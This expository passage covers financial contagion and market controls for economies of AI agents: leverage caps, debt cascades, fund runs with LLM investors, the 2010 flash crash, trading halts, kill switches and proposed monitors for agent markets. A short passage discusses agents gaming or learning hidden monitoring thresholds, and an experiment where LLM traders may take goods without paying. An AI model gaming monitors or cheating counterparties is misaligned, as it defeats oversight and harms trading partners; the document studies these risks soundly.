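Prudent lenders often lower the cap when prices become volatile. If the lender in the worked case responds to the first 5% fall by cutting the cap from 5 to 4, the fund must sell $17.5 million instead of $10 million. If the cap drops to 4 before any fall in price, the fund must sell $10 million even though it has lost nothing.

Thurner and colleagues tested a cap of this kind:

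$$\lambda_t = \max\left[1,\ \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + 100\,\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the price over the last ten steps. If the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.10, a maximum of 10 shrinks from 8 to 5. This cap is never looser than a fixed one at $\lambda_{\max}$. Yet it caused more defaults when $\lambda_{\max}$ was between about 7 and 15, because it made all the funds sell at once.

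Poledna, Thurner and colleagues repeated the test in *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013), using a rule modelled on Basle II, an international standard for bank regulation. Their borrowing cap stays at its maximum in calm markets and halves when volatility rises to twice a benchmark. They also let funds sell short, which means borrowing the asset and selling it to profit if its price falls. They ran each setting 100 times for 50,000 steps, with each step representing five trading days.

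Compared with a fixed cap on leverage, the Basle II rule made the most aggressive fund less likely to default when maximum leverage was low, but more likely to default when the maximum was above about 11. The banks, which the rule was written to protect, lost less under it at every level of leverage.

The researchers then required every fund to insure its loans fully with options, contracts that pay out if the price drops too far. The banks lost nothing, because the simulation assumes that whoever sells the insurance never fails. But the insurance became more expensive as volatility rose, so the funds again had to cut back at the same time. Once the maximum was high, there were again more defaults than under a fixed cap.

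All the funds in these simulations agree on the asset's value, which makes them act more in unison than real funds would. Poledna and colleagues found less synchronised behaviour when the funds' valuations differed. But lending agents that share one risk formula would tighten their caps at the same moment, as the simulated bank does.

The simplest option for a lender is a low, fixed cap on borrowing. In the simulation, defaults rose steeply as the fixed cap went from 1 to about 8. Regulators can also set requirements that tighten during credit booms, when funds have time to adjust. Thurner and colleagues briefly mention another possibility. If a fund never sells into a falling market, and a failed fund's lender keeps the collateral instead of selling it, the feedback disappears. The lender then bears the risk that the price never recovers, so it needs enough capital of its own to absorb the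 loss.

### How one default causes the next

The bank in these simulations survives no matter how much it loses. Real lenders also owe money, and when several agents owe one another, how much each can pay depends on how much the others pay it.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out everyone's payments at once. An agent pays its debts in full if it can. If it can't, it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share that in proportion to what it owes them. With $L_i$ for agent $i$'s total debts, $e_i$ for its cash from outside the network, and $a_{ji}$ for the share of $j$'s debts that it owes to $i$, the payments $p_i$ satisfy

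$$p_i = \min\Big(L_i,\ e_i + \sum_j a_{ji}\,p_j\Big).$$

For example, a shop owes its wholesaler $60,000. The wholesaler has $6,000 in cash and owes $40,000 to a dairy and a $20,000 rebate to the shop. The dairy owes nothing. The shop normally has $45,000 in cash, so everybody can pay. Then its cold store fails and it loses $15,000.

If the rebate arrives in full, the shop has $50,000 to pay a bill of $60,000. That leaves the wholesaler with $56,000, so it can't pay the full rebate, which reduces what the shop can pay, and so on. In thousands of dollars, the process settles where

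$$p_{\text{shop}} = 30 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,p_{\text{wholesaler}}, \qquad p_{\text{wholesaler}} = 6 + p_{\text{shop}},$$

so the shop pays 48 and the wholesaler pays 54.

| | Owes | Pays | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $60,000 | $48,000 | $5,000 |
| Wholesaler | $60,000 | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| Dairy | – | – | $4,000 |

The shop and the wholesaler have lost everything they were worth, and the dairy is short by $4,000. The losses add up to the $15,000 that the cold store cost, because clearing debts only passes a loss along. Bankruptcy usually adds costs of its own, such as lawyers' fees or losses from selling stock in a hurry. If each of the two bankruptcies destroys another $6,000, both firms can pay only $36,000 and the dairy's loss grows from $4,000 to $16,000.

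Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, that it is unique under mild conditions, and that a fast algorithm finds it. The conditions exclude cases such as two agents with no cash who each owe the other $10, where it is consistent for both to pay in full or for neither to pay. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, settles such cases by assuming that agents pay nothing if there is no outside money to start the payments, and proves that every system then has exactly one solution. A marketplace that records all its agents' debts could therefore compute in advance who would fail after a given shock.

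### Buffers, exposure limits and a tax on dangerous loans

A capital buffer is money that an agent keeps to absorb losses. If the wholesaler had held $10,000 in cash instead of $6,000, it could have paid everyone in full even though the shop fell $10,000 short, and the chain of defaults would have stopped there. But it is hard to know beforehand which agent will need the extra $4,000, and requiring every agent to hold it ties up cash that most will never use.

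An exposure limit caps what any one debtor may owe a creditor. The shop's debt was ten times what the wholesaler was worth. If no customer could owe the wholesaler more than the wholesaler was worth, no single default could bankrupt it. The limit makes a good behavioural rule because an agent knows who owes it money and can refuse further credit on its own. The limit offers little protection when many customers fail together, as they would in a price war.

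Neither rule accounts for what happens further along the chain. A loan to an agent that owes money to half the market is more dangerous than a loan of the same size to an agent that owes nothing, but the lender has no reason to care about the difference. Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, calculated the danger of each loan between Austrian banks and found that it varied by a factor of a thousand among loans of the same size. They proposed taxing each loan in proportion to its danger.

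Their calculation starts with a measure called DebtRank. Suppose bank $i$ fails. Each of its creditors loses some share of its capital, those creditors' own creditors suffer in proportion, and the distress spreads until every affected bank has passed it on once. The DebtRank $R_i$ is the share of the network's economic value that ends up affected. If $p_i$ is now the chance that bank $i$ defaults and $V$ is the total value, the expected loss to the system is roughly

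$$EL = V\sum_i p_i R_i.$$

The tax on a new loan is $\zeta \max(0, \Delta EL)$, where $\Delta EL is the change in expected loss that the loan causes and $\zeta$ sets the rate. A loan that doesn't increase expected loss is therefore tax-free. Before borrowing, a bank asks the central bank what the tax would be on a loan from each possible lender, then picks the lender with the lowest total of interest and tax.

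Poledna and Thurner tested the tax in a simulated economy of 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households, with 10,000 runs of 500 steps for each policy. Without a tax, cascades could cause all 20 banks to fail. With the tax at $\zeta = 0.02$, the largest cascade was less than half that size and the very large losses disappeared. A flat tax of 0.2% on every loan between banks barely changed the pattern of cascades but sharply reduced lending. *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about flat taxes through mathematical analysis.

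This is good evidence that it matters who borrows from whom, but the tax did less than its promoters claim. A cascade could still destroy several of the 20 banks in the taxed network, which they describe as practically free of systemic risk. They also report that the volume of lending hardly changed, but in their network statistics the average bank's debts to other banks, weighted by size, were 38.4 without a tax, 32.4 with the flat tax and 25.4 with the systemic risk tax. Those figures exclude debts that banks could cancel against each other, which may explain part of the discrepancy. At $\zeta = 1$, average losses halved again, but so did lending.

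The same economy had been used to test the extra capital that the Basel III rules require of systemically important banks. Poledna and Thurner report that it helped only when it was larger than the rules specify, and that it then reduced efficiency.

In an agent economy, the tax requires a central authority that can see every debt and every agent's capital. Agents could avoid the tax by lending to each other elsewhere, which is why Poledna and Thurner say it would have to apply globally. The tax also covers only losses that spread through loans. The funds in the margin-call simulations owed each other nothing and ruined each other because their forced sales pushed down the price, so their DebtRank would not have shown the risk.

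### Runs on a fund

Investors can force sales too, by asking for their money back. A run is a rush of withdrawals by investors who leave mainly because they expect others to. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests whether software agents acting as investors run.

Their fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must each decide whether to redeem or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because selling in a hurry is costly, and the investors who stay bear the difference. If $W$ others redeem, staying pays

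$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W}\times 2\theta,$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures the health of the fund's investments. At $\theta = 0.6$, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems and 0.79 if the other 29 do. Both a full run and no run at all are then self-fulfilling. Below 0.5 it is always best to redeem, and above about 0.76 it is always best to stay.

The researchers compared Q-learning investors, trained over 500,000 rounds of the game, with investors run by DeepSeek's R1 language model. Each LLM investor received the same description of the game in a separate request. Both kinds chose correctly when $\theta$ was very low or very high. In between, the Q-learners all switched at a $\theta$ of about 0.56, while the LLM investors split. Some predicted that the others would stay, and some that they might leave. Their written reasoning was sound, but they had no basis for choosing between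 these predictions.

Next, the researchers made $\theta$ the probability that the investments pay off. Investors who stay get nothing if the investments fail. The average payoffs and the LLM investors' behavior stayed the same, but the Q-learners began to run even when $\theta$ was well above 0.76.

A run of failures could lead a Q-learner to redeem even when staying was worth more on average, because the learner cut its estimate of the value of staying by a tenth after each failure. At $\theta = 0.8$, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Five failures in a row lower that estimate to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a streak is about 1 in 3,000, but over so many rounds most learners will have one. A learner that then redeems no longer observes the payoff from staying, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never correct the mistake.

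When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of $\theta$, the LLM investors became more predictable because they all now reasoned that others would redeem below some cut-off. They settled close to the cut-off that theory predicts. The Q-learners, by contrast, redeemed too often when the readings were noisy, though less often than they did under the risk of default.

So a fund's manager would need to know what kind of agents the fund's investors use. But these results come from one language model, and Anand and colleagues gave it the exact payoff formula, which no real investor has.

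The formula suggests an exit charge as a remedy. If an investor who redeems received 0.80 instead of 1, the fund would sell assets worth exactly 1 for each departure, and staying would pay $2\theta$ whatever the others did. A charge that covers the cost of hurried sales would therefore remove the incentive to redeem just because others do. It would not stop the Q-learners from running, because they learned to do so from past defaults.

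### No borrowing at all

The simplest rule is to forbid debt. Without debt, leverage is 1 and the forced-sale formula gives zero, so there are no margin calls. An agent that owes nothing can't default on a loan or pass its losses to a creditor. If the ban covers unpaid invoices as well as loans, it also prevents the chain of defaults from the shop to the dairy.

Strict borrowing limits make markets work less well in ordinary times. When Poledna and colleagues raised the fixed cap from 1 to 10, everyday volatility fell by nearly half, because funds with more money to spend did more to correct mispricing. Trading more than tripled as the cap rose from 1 to 3, partly because the simulation does not allow short selling at a cap of 1. A ban on borrowing therefore trades rare crashes for larger daily swings. Under such a ban, a shop in the town could stock only as much milk as it could pay for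 that morning, even if it was certain to sell more by the evening.

An owner who breaks the ban will also tend to earn more until the next crash, so the ban needs enforcement. This is easier than it sounds for software, because a payment system can refuse any purchase that exceeds an agent's balance, and a designer can prove that this keeps the balance from going negative. But agents still have expenses such as rent, and these can bankrupt them even if they never borrow. The firms in Karten, Crow and Jin's price war had no lenders, yet most of those run by Gemini went bankrupt when none of them were stabilizing firms.

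A standard approximation shows how large the remaining risk is. Let $\mu$ be a firm's average daily profit after fixed expenses, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that profit, and $C$ its cash. If $\mu$ is positive, one day's result doesn't affect the next, and the firm keeps all its profits, the chance that its cash ever runs out is about

$$e^{-2\mu C/\sigma^2}.$$

If $\mu$ is zero or negative, the firm eventually fails. Suppose a shop has no debt and $100 in cash, and earns $11 a day before fixed expenses of $10, with a standard deviation of $10. Its chance of failing is about 14%. If the rent goes up by 50 cents a day, the chance rises to 37%. At the old rent, the shop would need about $230 in cash to reduce the chance to 1%. A ban on borrowing should therefore come with a minimum cash reserve that rises with an agent's fixed expenses.

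## Trading halts, price limits and other controls on the market

Cash reserves and borrowing limits prepare each agent for trouble. While prices are falling, the venue where agents trade can also pause trading, refuse certain orders or make trades more expensive. Stock exchanges have used such controls for decades, and many of today's versions were introduced in response to the flash crash of May 2010, which lasted little more than half an hour.

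### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is the source of these figures. It is a joint report by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

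The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. In its only other sale this large in the previous year, it combined manual and automated orders, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

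A volume rule didn't make sense here because heavy trading did not mean that there were many buyers. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second, which were passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators found that in 14 seconds just before the low, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

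A small model shows why this is dangerous. Let $B$ be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the fund, and let $m$ be the number of times that fast traders resell each contract the fund sells. Total volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,(1+m)\,V_{t-1}.$$

If $B$ is 10,000 contracts and nobody resells, the fund's sales settle at 989 contracts a minute. With four resales of each contract they settle at 1,636, and with nine at 9,000. Above about ten resales they never settle, because each minute's sales add enough volume that the fund sells even more in the next. These numbers are illustrative, but any agent that measures demand by counting trades is exposed to the same loop.

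In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to work out who was buying. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000. Long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them probably sold the underlying shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market.

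Shortly before the low, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated earlier. By 2:45:28, the orders waiting to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, reported that sales of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. Those sales, worth roughly $58 million, cut the price of a contract on the whole index by 1.2%.

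Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and price changes was the same that day as on the three previous days. These traders had always held very little. Their limited capacity was part of the problem, but a monitor looking for abnormal behaviour by individual agents would have had little reason to flag them.

The drop set off the exchange's automatic pause, which guards against cascades of stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If executing these orders would move the E-mini more than 6 points, trading stops for five seconds. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders execute. The exchange then reopens with the same kind of auction it uses each morning. The price stabilised after the pause on 6 May, began to recover, and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08.

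The fund's share of the blame is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that the data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

### What five seconds could and could not do

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery, because it gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME built the pause, so it was not a neutral judge, and we can't know what would have happened without it. But the timing supports CME's explanation, and so does the fund's behaviour afterwards. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising, so the recovery came from an increase in buyers rather than an end to the selling.

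A halt is therefore useful when buyers want the asset at the current price but have not had time to act. It does much less to prevent sales that agents are forced to make, because a fund that owes its lender $10 million after a margin call still owes that amount when trading resumes.

The pause also covered only one product. CME Group pointed out that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in all three, but orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

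Some of these trades were made at a penny a share against stub quotes, absurdly low bids that market makers posted only because they had to post something. CME asked regulators to abolish stub quotes and to set uniform rules for cancelling mistaken trades. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, which helped the sellers. But a trader who buys during a crash and resells can lose money if the exchange cancels only the purchase, so uncertainty about cancellation deters buyers when they are most needed.

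### Market-wide halts and price bands

In 2010 the United States already had a halt for the whole stock market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and that year's crash stopped just short of that. The current version uses the S&P 500. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It is hard to say how much good it did, because no comparable market faced the same news without a halt.

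A market-wide halt keeps orders from moving to another venue. But it also stops trade in thousands of healthy shares, so regulators set the threshold high, and it does nothing about a crash in a single share. US exchanges introduced price bands for such crashes in 2013. A large company's share cannot normally trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The exchange refuses trades outside the band before they happen, which rules out trades at a penny.

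A band based on a moving average can miss a steady fall. If a share falls by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the latest price, so the share never reaches the edge of the band and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. A steady fall has to reach about 2% a minute to trigger one. A fixed reference price, such as the previous close, would pause trading during slow falls, but also on many days when the news justifies a large change.

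Bands on different products can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Many exchange-traded products are baskets of shares, and the traders who normally keep a basket's price in line with its contents could not do so while some of those shares were paused. An agent economy would have the same problem wherever one agent's price depends on several others'. For example, if the town's marketplace paused trade in milk, the agents selling cheese would have to guess their costs.

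### The rush to sell before a halt

Agents that know a halt is coming may sell early to avoid being locked in. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model how this can make prices less stable. Economists call this early selling the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the chance that trading stops before an agent can sell, $c$ the cost of being unable to sell, and $d$ the discount it must accept to sell immediately. It sells now if

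$$q\,c > d.$$

An agent that must raise $10,000 today, and would pay a $400 penalty if it failed, will accept a 1% discount ($100) if it thinks the chance of a halt, $q$, is above 25%. Its sale lowers the price, which raises $q$ for all the other agents.

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended the day's trading. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. It hit both again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and reached the second only a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system the next day and blamed a magnet effect.

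Investors that week were also frightened by the falling yuan and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the episode does not prove that the halt caused the selling. It does show that a 15-minute pause achieves little when the next threshold is only two percentage points away and reaching it would prevent anyone from selling until the next day.

Software agents might be worse than people in this respect, because they can know the thresholds exactly, and agents built on the same model may estimate $q$ the same way and sell at the same moment. Wide gaps between thresholds reduce the incentive. Price bands also reduce it, because an agent can still trade inside the band if it finds a buyer.

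### Transaction taxes

A tax on each trade discourages agents from trading often. At a rate of 0.1%, an investor who buys and later sells once a year pays 0.2% of their capital in tax, while an agent that does this on each of 250 trading days a year pays half of its capital. The charge per price comparison that Kephart and colleagues proposed for pricing agents works similarly.

Supporters of such a tax usually argue that fast speculation makes prices unstable, but the tax also drives away some of the orders that absorb other traders' sales. In *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, Paolo Pellizzari and Frank Westerhoff (2009) simulated a market whose traders could stop trading when it became less profitable. In a continuous double auction, where traders' own orders absorb each sale, the tax was unlikely to calm prices because each remaining order moved the price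 more. Where specialist dealers stood ready to trade large amounts, the tax could reduce volatility.

Their finding has a simple arithmetic behind it. If the tax removes a share $a$ of the orders that push the price and a share $b$ of the orders that absorb them, a typical price move changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

If dealers stay in the market whatever happens, none of the orders that absorb price pressure are lost ($b = 0$), so any reduction in speculation makes price moves smaller. But if a tax removes 30% of the orders that push the price and 40% of the orders that absorb the pressure, price moves get 17% larger.

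Traders can also leave for another market. After Sweden doubled its tax on share trades to 2% in 1986, much of the trading in its largest companies moved to London. An agent that can open an account on another marketplace in seconds would presumably move more easily.

### Testing several controls in the same market

Most evidence on market controls concerns one control at a time. In *Market stability vs. market resilience* (2019), Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano compared several controls in one agent-based model. In the model, slow traders switch between following trends and trading on fundamental value. Fast traders act when the price moves enough, and can cancel orders that no longer look profitable. Flash crashes arise from the interaction between the two groups. In this line of work, a flash crash is a price fall of at least 5% that reverses within 30 simulated minutes.

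Halting before a trade that would move the price too far worked best. It greatly reduced volatility and eliminated flash crashes. Halting only after the price had moved left volatility unchanged and made crashes last longer. The 2010 pause was closer to the first kind, because CME's software checked stop orders before executing them.

Leal and Napoletano also tried a minimum time before a trader may cancel an order, a fee for cancelling, and a transaction tax. Each made flash crashes rarer but longer, because the fast traders who start the crashes also help prices recover. A designer who cares about agents that must raise cash within the hour may prefer many short crashes to a few long ones.

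The tax did better here than in Pellizzari and Westerhoff's continuous auction, although both models match orders in a similar way. This is probably because the tax in the newer model mostly drives out the fast traders whose orders cause the crashes, so $a$ is larger than $b$. If so, a designer needs to know who trades in a market, as well as how it matches orders, to predict what a tax will do.

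The success of the early-acting halt deserves some caution because the simulated traders follow set rules and do not anticipate a halt. The simulation therefore could not produce the rush that China experienced.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

Exchanges could also replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and then execute them together at one price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

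Suppose three buyers each want one unit, at $99, $95 and $90, and an agent wants to sell three units at any price. In continuous trading, it sells to each buyer in turn and the price drops to $90. If the exchange instead waits one second and two more buyers arrive, bidding $98 and $97, the three highest bids are $99, $98 and $97, and all three units sell at $97. The auction that reopened the E-mini on 6 May worked the same way, collecting orders for five seconds.

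Budish and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different problem. When news changes what a contract is worth, a trader who is slightly faster than the rest can buy at the old price before anyone withdraws it. They studied price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Traders spent heavily on speed, and between 2005 and 2011 the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. The trading records studied by Kirilenko and colleagues also suggest that faster traders profit from buying at old prices, since prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders had bought.

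If a market holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before the auction, or one time in a thousand. Market makers then risk less by leaving their orders in place, which should keep more buyers in the market. This argument is based on theory and evidence of the speed race, not on a test of whether batch auctions have this effect. Some exchanges have used batch auctions, including Taiwan's until 2020, but an exchange that adopts them when others don't may lose traders who want to trade immediately.

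The interval between auctions has to suit the speed of the agents. If one LLM agent reacts to news in one minute and another in four, the faster one keeps its advantage when auctions run every second. The town's wholesale milk market could hold one auction a day and lose very little. Longer intervals would not stop the kind of bubble that Saxena and colleagues observed, because all the forecasters already acted at the same time.

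### Order limits and kill switches

The controls described so far apply to all agents at once. A venue or broker can also check each agent's orders before they reach the market and shut out an agent that malfunctions.

In the United States, an SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size looks like an error. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. EU rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. These firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every venue.

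On 1 August 2012, such checks failed at Knight Capital, a large American broker. While handling 212 customer orders, a faulty program sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. The US rule was already in force, and the SEC later fined Knight for breaking it. A limit that a venue enforces is therefore stronger protection than a legal duty to have one.

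Kill switches are also incomplete, because cancelling an agent's unexecuted orders doesn't affect the assets it has already bought. Someone then has to decide whether to hold those assets or sell them, possibly in a falling market.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM traders and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven have published code, none of which enforces loss or position limits outside the model. The most popular system, TradingAgents, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. A firm losing money as fast as Knight did would lose about $40 million in that time.

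These are research prototypes with no code that connects them to a broker. A company that trades real money with them could add limits, and a US broker with direct market access must apply its own, but anyone who copies a published design gets no limits by default. Writing a limit into the model's prompt is not an adequate substitute, because the model may ignore it, and a model that needs four minutes to answer cannot apply it in time.

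In 2010 a five-second halt was long enough for programs to send new buy orders, but LLM agents that need four minutes to decide would still be considering news from before the halt when trading resumed. If a market depends on such agents as buyers, a halt has to last at least as long as one of their decisions, and longer halts do more harm to everyone who needs cash.

### Stopping an agent without selling its holdings

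Wang and Saxena argue that when an agent breaches its loss limit, it should be stopped from trading, not made to sell its holdings to avoid further losses. They compared the two rules in a simulated market with a loss limit of 3%. Agents that were stopped could no longer deepen a fall that had started elsewhere. When agents had to sell, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

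CME's pause guards against this cascade, which resembles the margin calls in the previous section, except that these agents have not borrowed anything. An owner who installs an automatic sale as a precaution makes the agent sell into a falling market, which is one of the most damaging things indebted funds do.

Stopping can trap the owner in a falling asset, but selling can leave the owner worse off. Wang and Saxena tested a true loss of value of 8%. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. This result applies to a single fall to a new level, not to a share on its way to zero. It also doesn't apply to an agent that has borrowed, because its lender can seize and sell the holdings.

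The simulation also includes traders who always buy when the price is below fundamental value, and the limits don't apply to them. If most of a market's buyers were agents with loss limits, stopping them all would leave few orders to buy, much as happened in the E-mini at 2:45. A limit that forbids sales but still lets an agent buy with its own cash might avoid this.

### Proposals for economies of AI agents

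*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes adapting several of these controls to markets in which AI agents deal with each other. Its circuit breakers would work in tiers. A monitor would watch for volatile prices and for signs that stock exchanges don't track, such as a jump in transactions between agents or one group taking over a shared resource. The first response would be local, such as raising transaction costs or capping how many requests a very active agent may send. The last would be to pause all non-essential agent activity. The paper presents this as a design and reports no tests of it.

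Tiers let an operator act early, because a local slowdown is much less disruptive than a general halt. In 2010, however, slowing trade in one place sent orders to venues with fewer buyers. Agents could avoid a slow sub-market in the same way unless the whole economy shares one monitor.

Under the proposal, full activity would resume only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is sensible if the anomaly might be an attack, but it could be far too slow for an ordinary crash. The SEC and CFTC took almost five months to publish their explanation of a fall that had reversed within the hour. An operator would need a rule that lets trading resume on incomplete information, as it did in the E-mini.

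Tomašev and colleagues would also keep details of the monitoring secret from the agents so that they cannot game it. This could weaken the magnet effect, because an agent cannot rush to trade before the market reaches a threshold it does not know. But agents that go through several halts can learn roughly where the thresholds are. An agent with debts to pay also legitimately needs to know when it might be unable to sell.

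Shutting down an agent with a kill switch does not stop work it has delegated to other agents, so the operator has to keep track of everything the agent started. For example, if a shop's purchasing agent has hired three others to find milk, the shop could shut it down at noon and still receive three deliveries.

They also suggest a tiny tax on interactions between agents, to discourage floods of offers and requests. They acknowledge its risks but do not model them. Going by Pellizzari and Westerhoff's result, the tax could make prices less stable if it mainly discourages agents that stand ready to trade.

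*Virtual Agent Economies*, by largely the same researchers, goes further and considers separating the agents' economy from the human one. The boundary is "permeable" to the extent that events in one economy can affect the other. For example, agents might use their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then do less damage to the human economy. This proposal is also untested.

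The researchers accept that a completely closed economy would be useless, since agents have to buy real things for real people. The rules therefore have to control what crosses the boundary and how quickly. A daily limit on how much of the agents' currency each owner may convert into dollars would slow the spread of losses, but it would also give owners a reason to convert at the first sign of trouble, as investors do in a run on a fund. The limit would also protect only money, so households would still go without milk if a crash stopped the town's purchasing agents from working, whatever currency the agents used.

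A stricter boundary would require people to approve each transaction that leaves the agent economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues doubt that this would be enough on its own, because agents can produce more transactions than people can check. They add that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. If one marketplace closes itself off, agents can connect to the human economy through another.

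Prediction Arena, a benchmark in which language models trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, already uses a more modest form of separation. It caps the size of each model's positions and gives each model its own account, so one model's mistakes can't use up another's money. But the benchmark measures how well models trade and doesn't test whether these limits would keep a market stable.

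Caps on individual accounts don't limit the total that all accounts hold. In the market used earlier to illustrate margin calls, each $1 million of sales lowered the price by 0.5%. If 1,000 agents in that market each held the maximum of $1,000 and all sold at once, the price would fall by 0.5%. If 50,000 agents did the same, they would sell $50 million and the price would fall by more than a fifth, even though none had exceeded its cap. To prevent this, the venue would have to limit the combined position of agents likely to act together, such as those that run on the same model, and it can do that only if owners have to declare which model they use.

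## Broken trades and fraud: mediation, contracts, sanctions and reputation

Trading halts and position limits are designed on the assumption that a trade goes through once both sides agree to it. When two agents trade directly rather than through an exchange, one can take the other's goods and send nothing back. If this happens often enough, agents stop trusting one another and stop trading.

### A trade in which cheating pays

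Suppose a dairy's agent and a bakery's agent agree to swap a crate of milk for a crate of bread. Each crate costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to the other side. The table gives the dairy's gain first and the bakery's second.

| | Bakery delivers | Bakery sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy delivers | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Dairy sends nothing | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The dairy is better off by 1 if it sends nothing, whatever the bakery does. The bakery can reason the same way, and if both send nothing, neither gains anything.

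An honest agent that always delivers can still afford to trade with some cheats. If $q$ is the chance that its partner delivers, its average gain is

$$2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1,$$

which is positive as long as more than a third of its partners are honest. Below that, it does better to stay at home. But each honest agent that leaves raises the share of cheats among those who remain, so the next one has more reason to leave too. The result is a crash in trade, even if no price has moved.

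### Eighteen traders under eight sets of rules

In July 2026, two researchers reported an experiment with the same costs and benefits. Their market had 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each of which produced one of three goods and wanted the other two. A fifth of all stock spoiled every round, so hoarding was wasteful. Agents could trade only with their neighbours in a network. They could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return. The researchers prompted them to maximise their own utility, the points they earned from consuming goods minus their costs, and not to care about fairness.

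Each market ran for 200 rounds. The first 50 rounds included only the original 18 agents, whom the researchers call honest although they were free to cheat. The researchers then added programs that always cheated: four in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight in round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 traders were programs that always cheated.

In one version of the market, agents could only send each other messages. Each of the other seven versions added a mechanism. The table shows the utility of the average honest agent.

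| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Monitor with fines | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Public reputation | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

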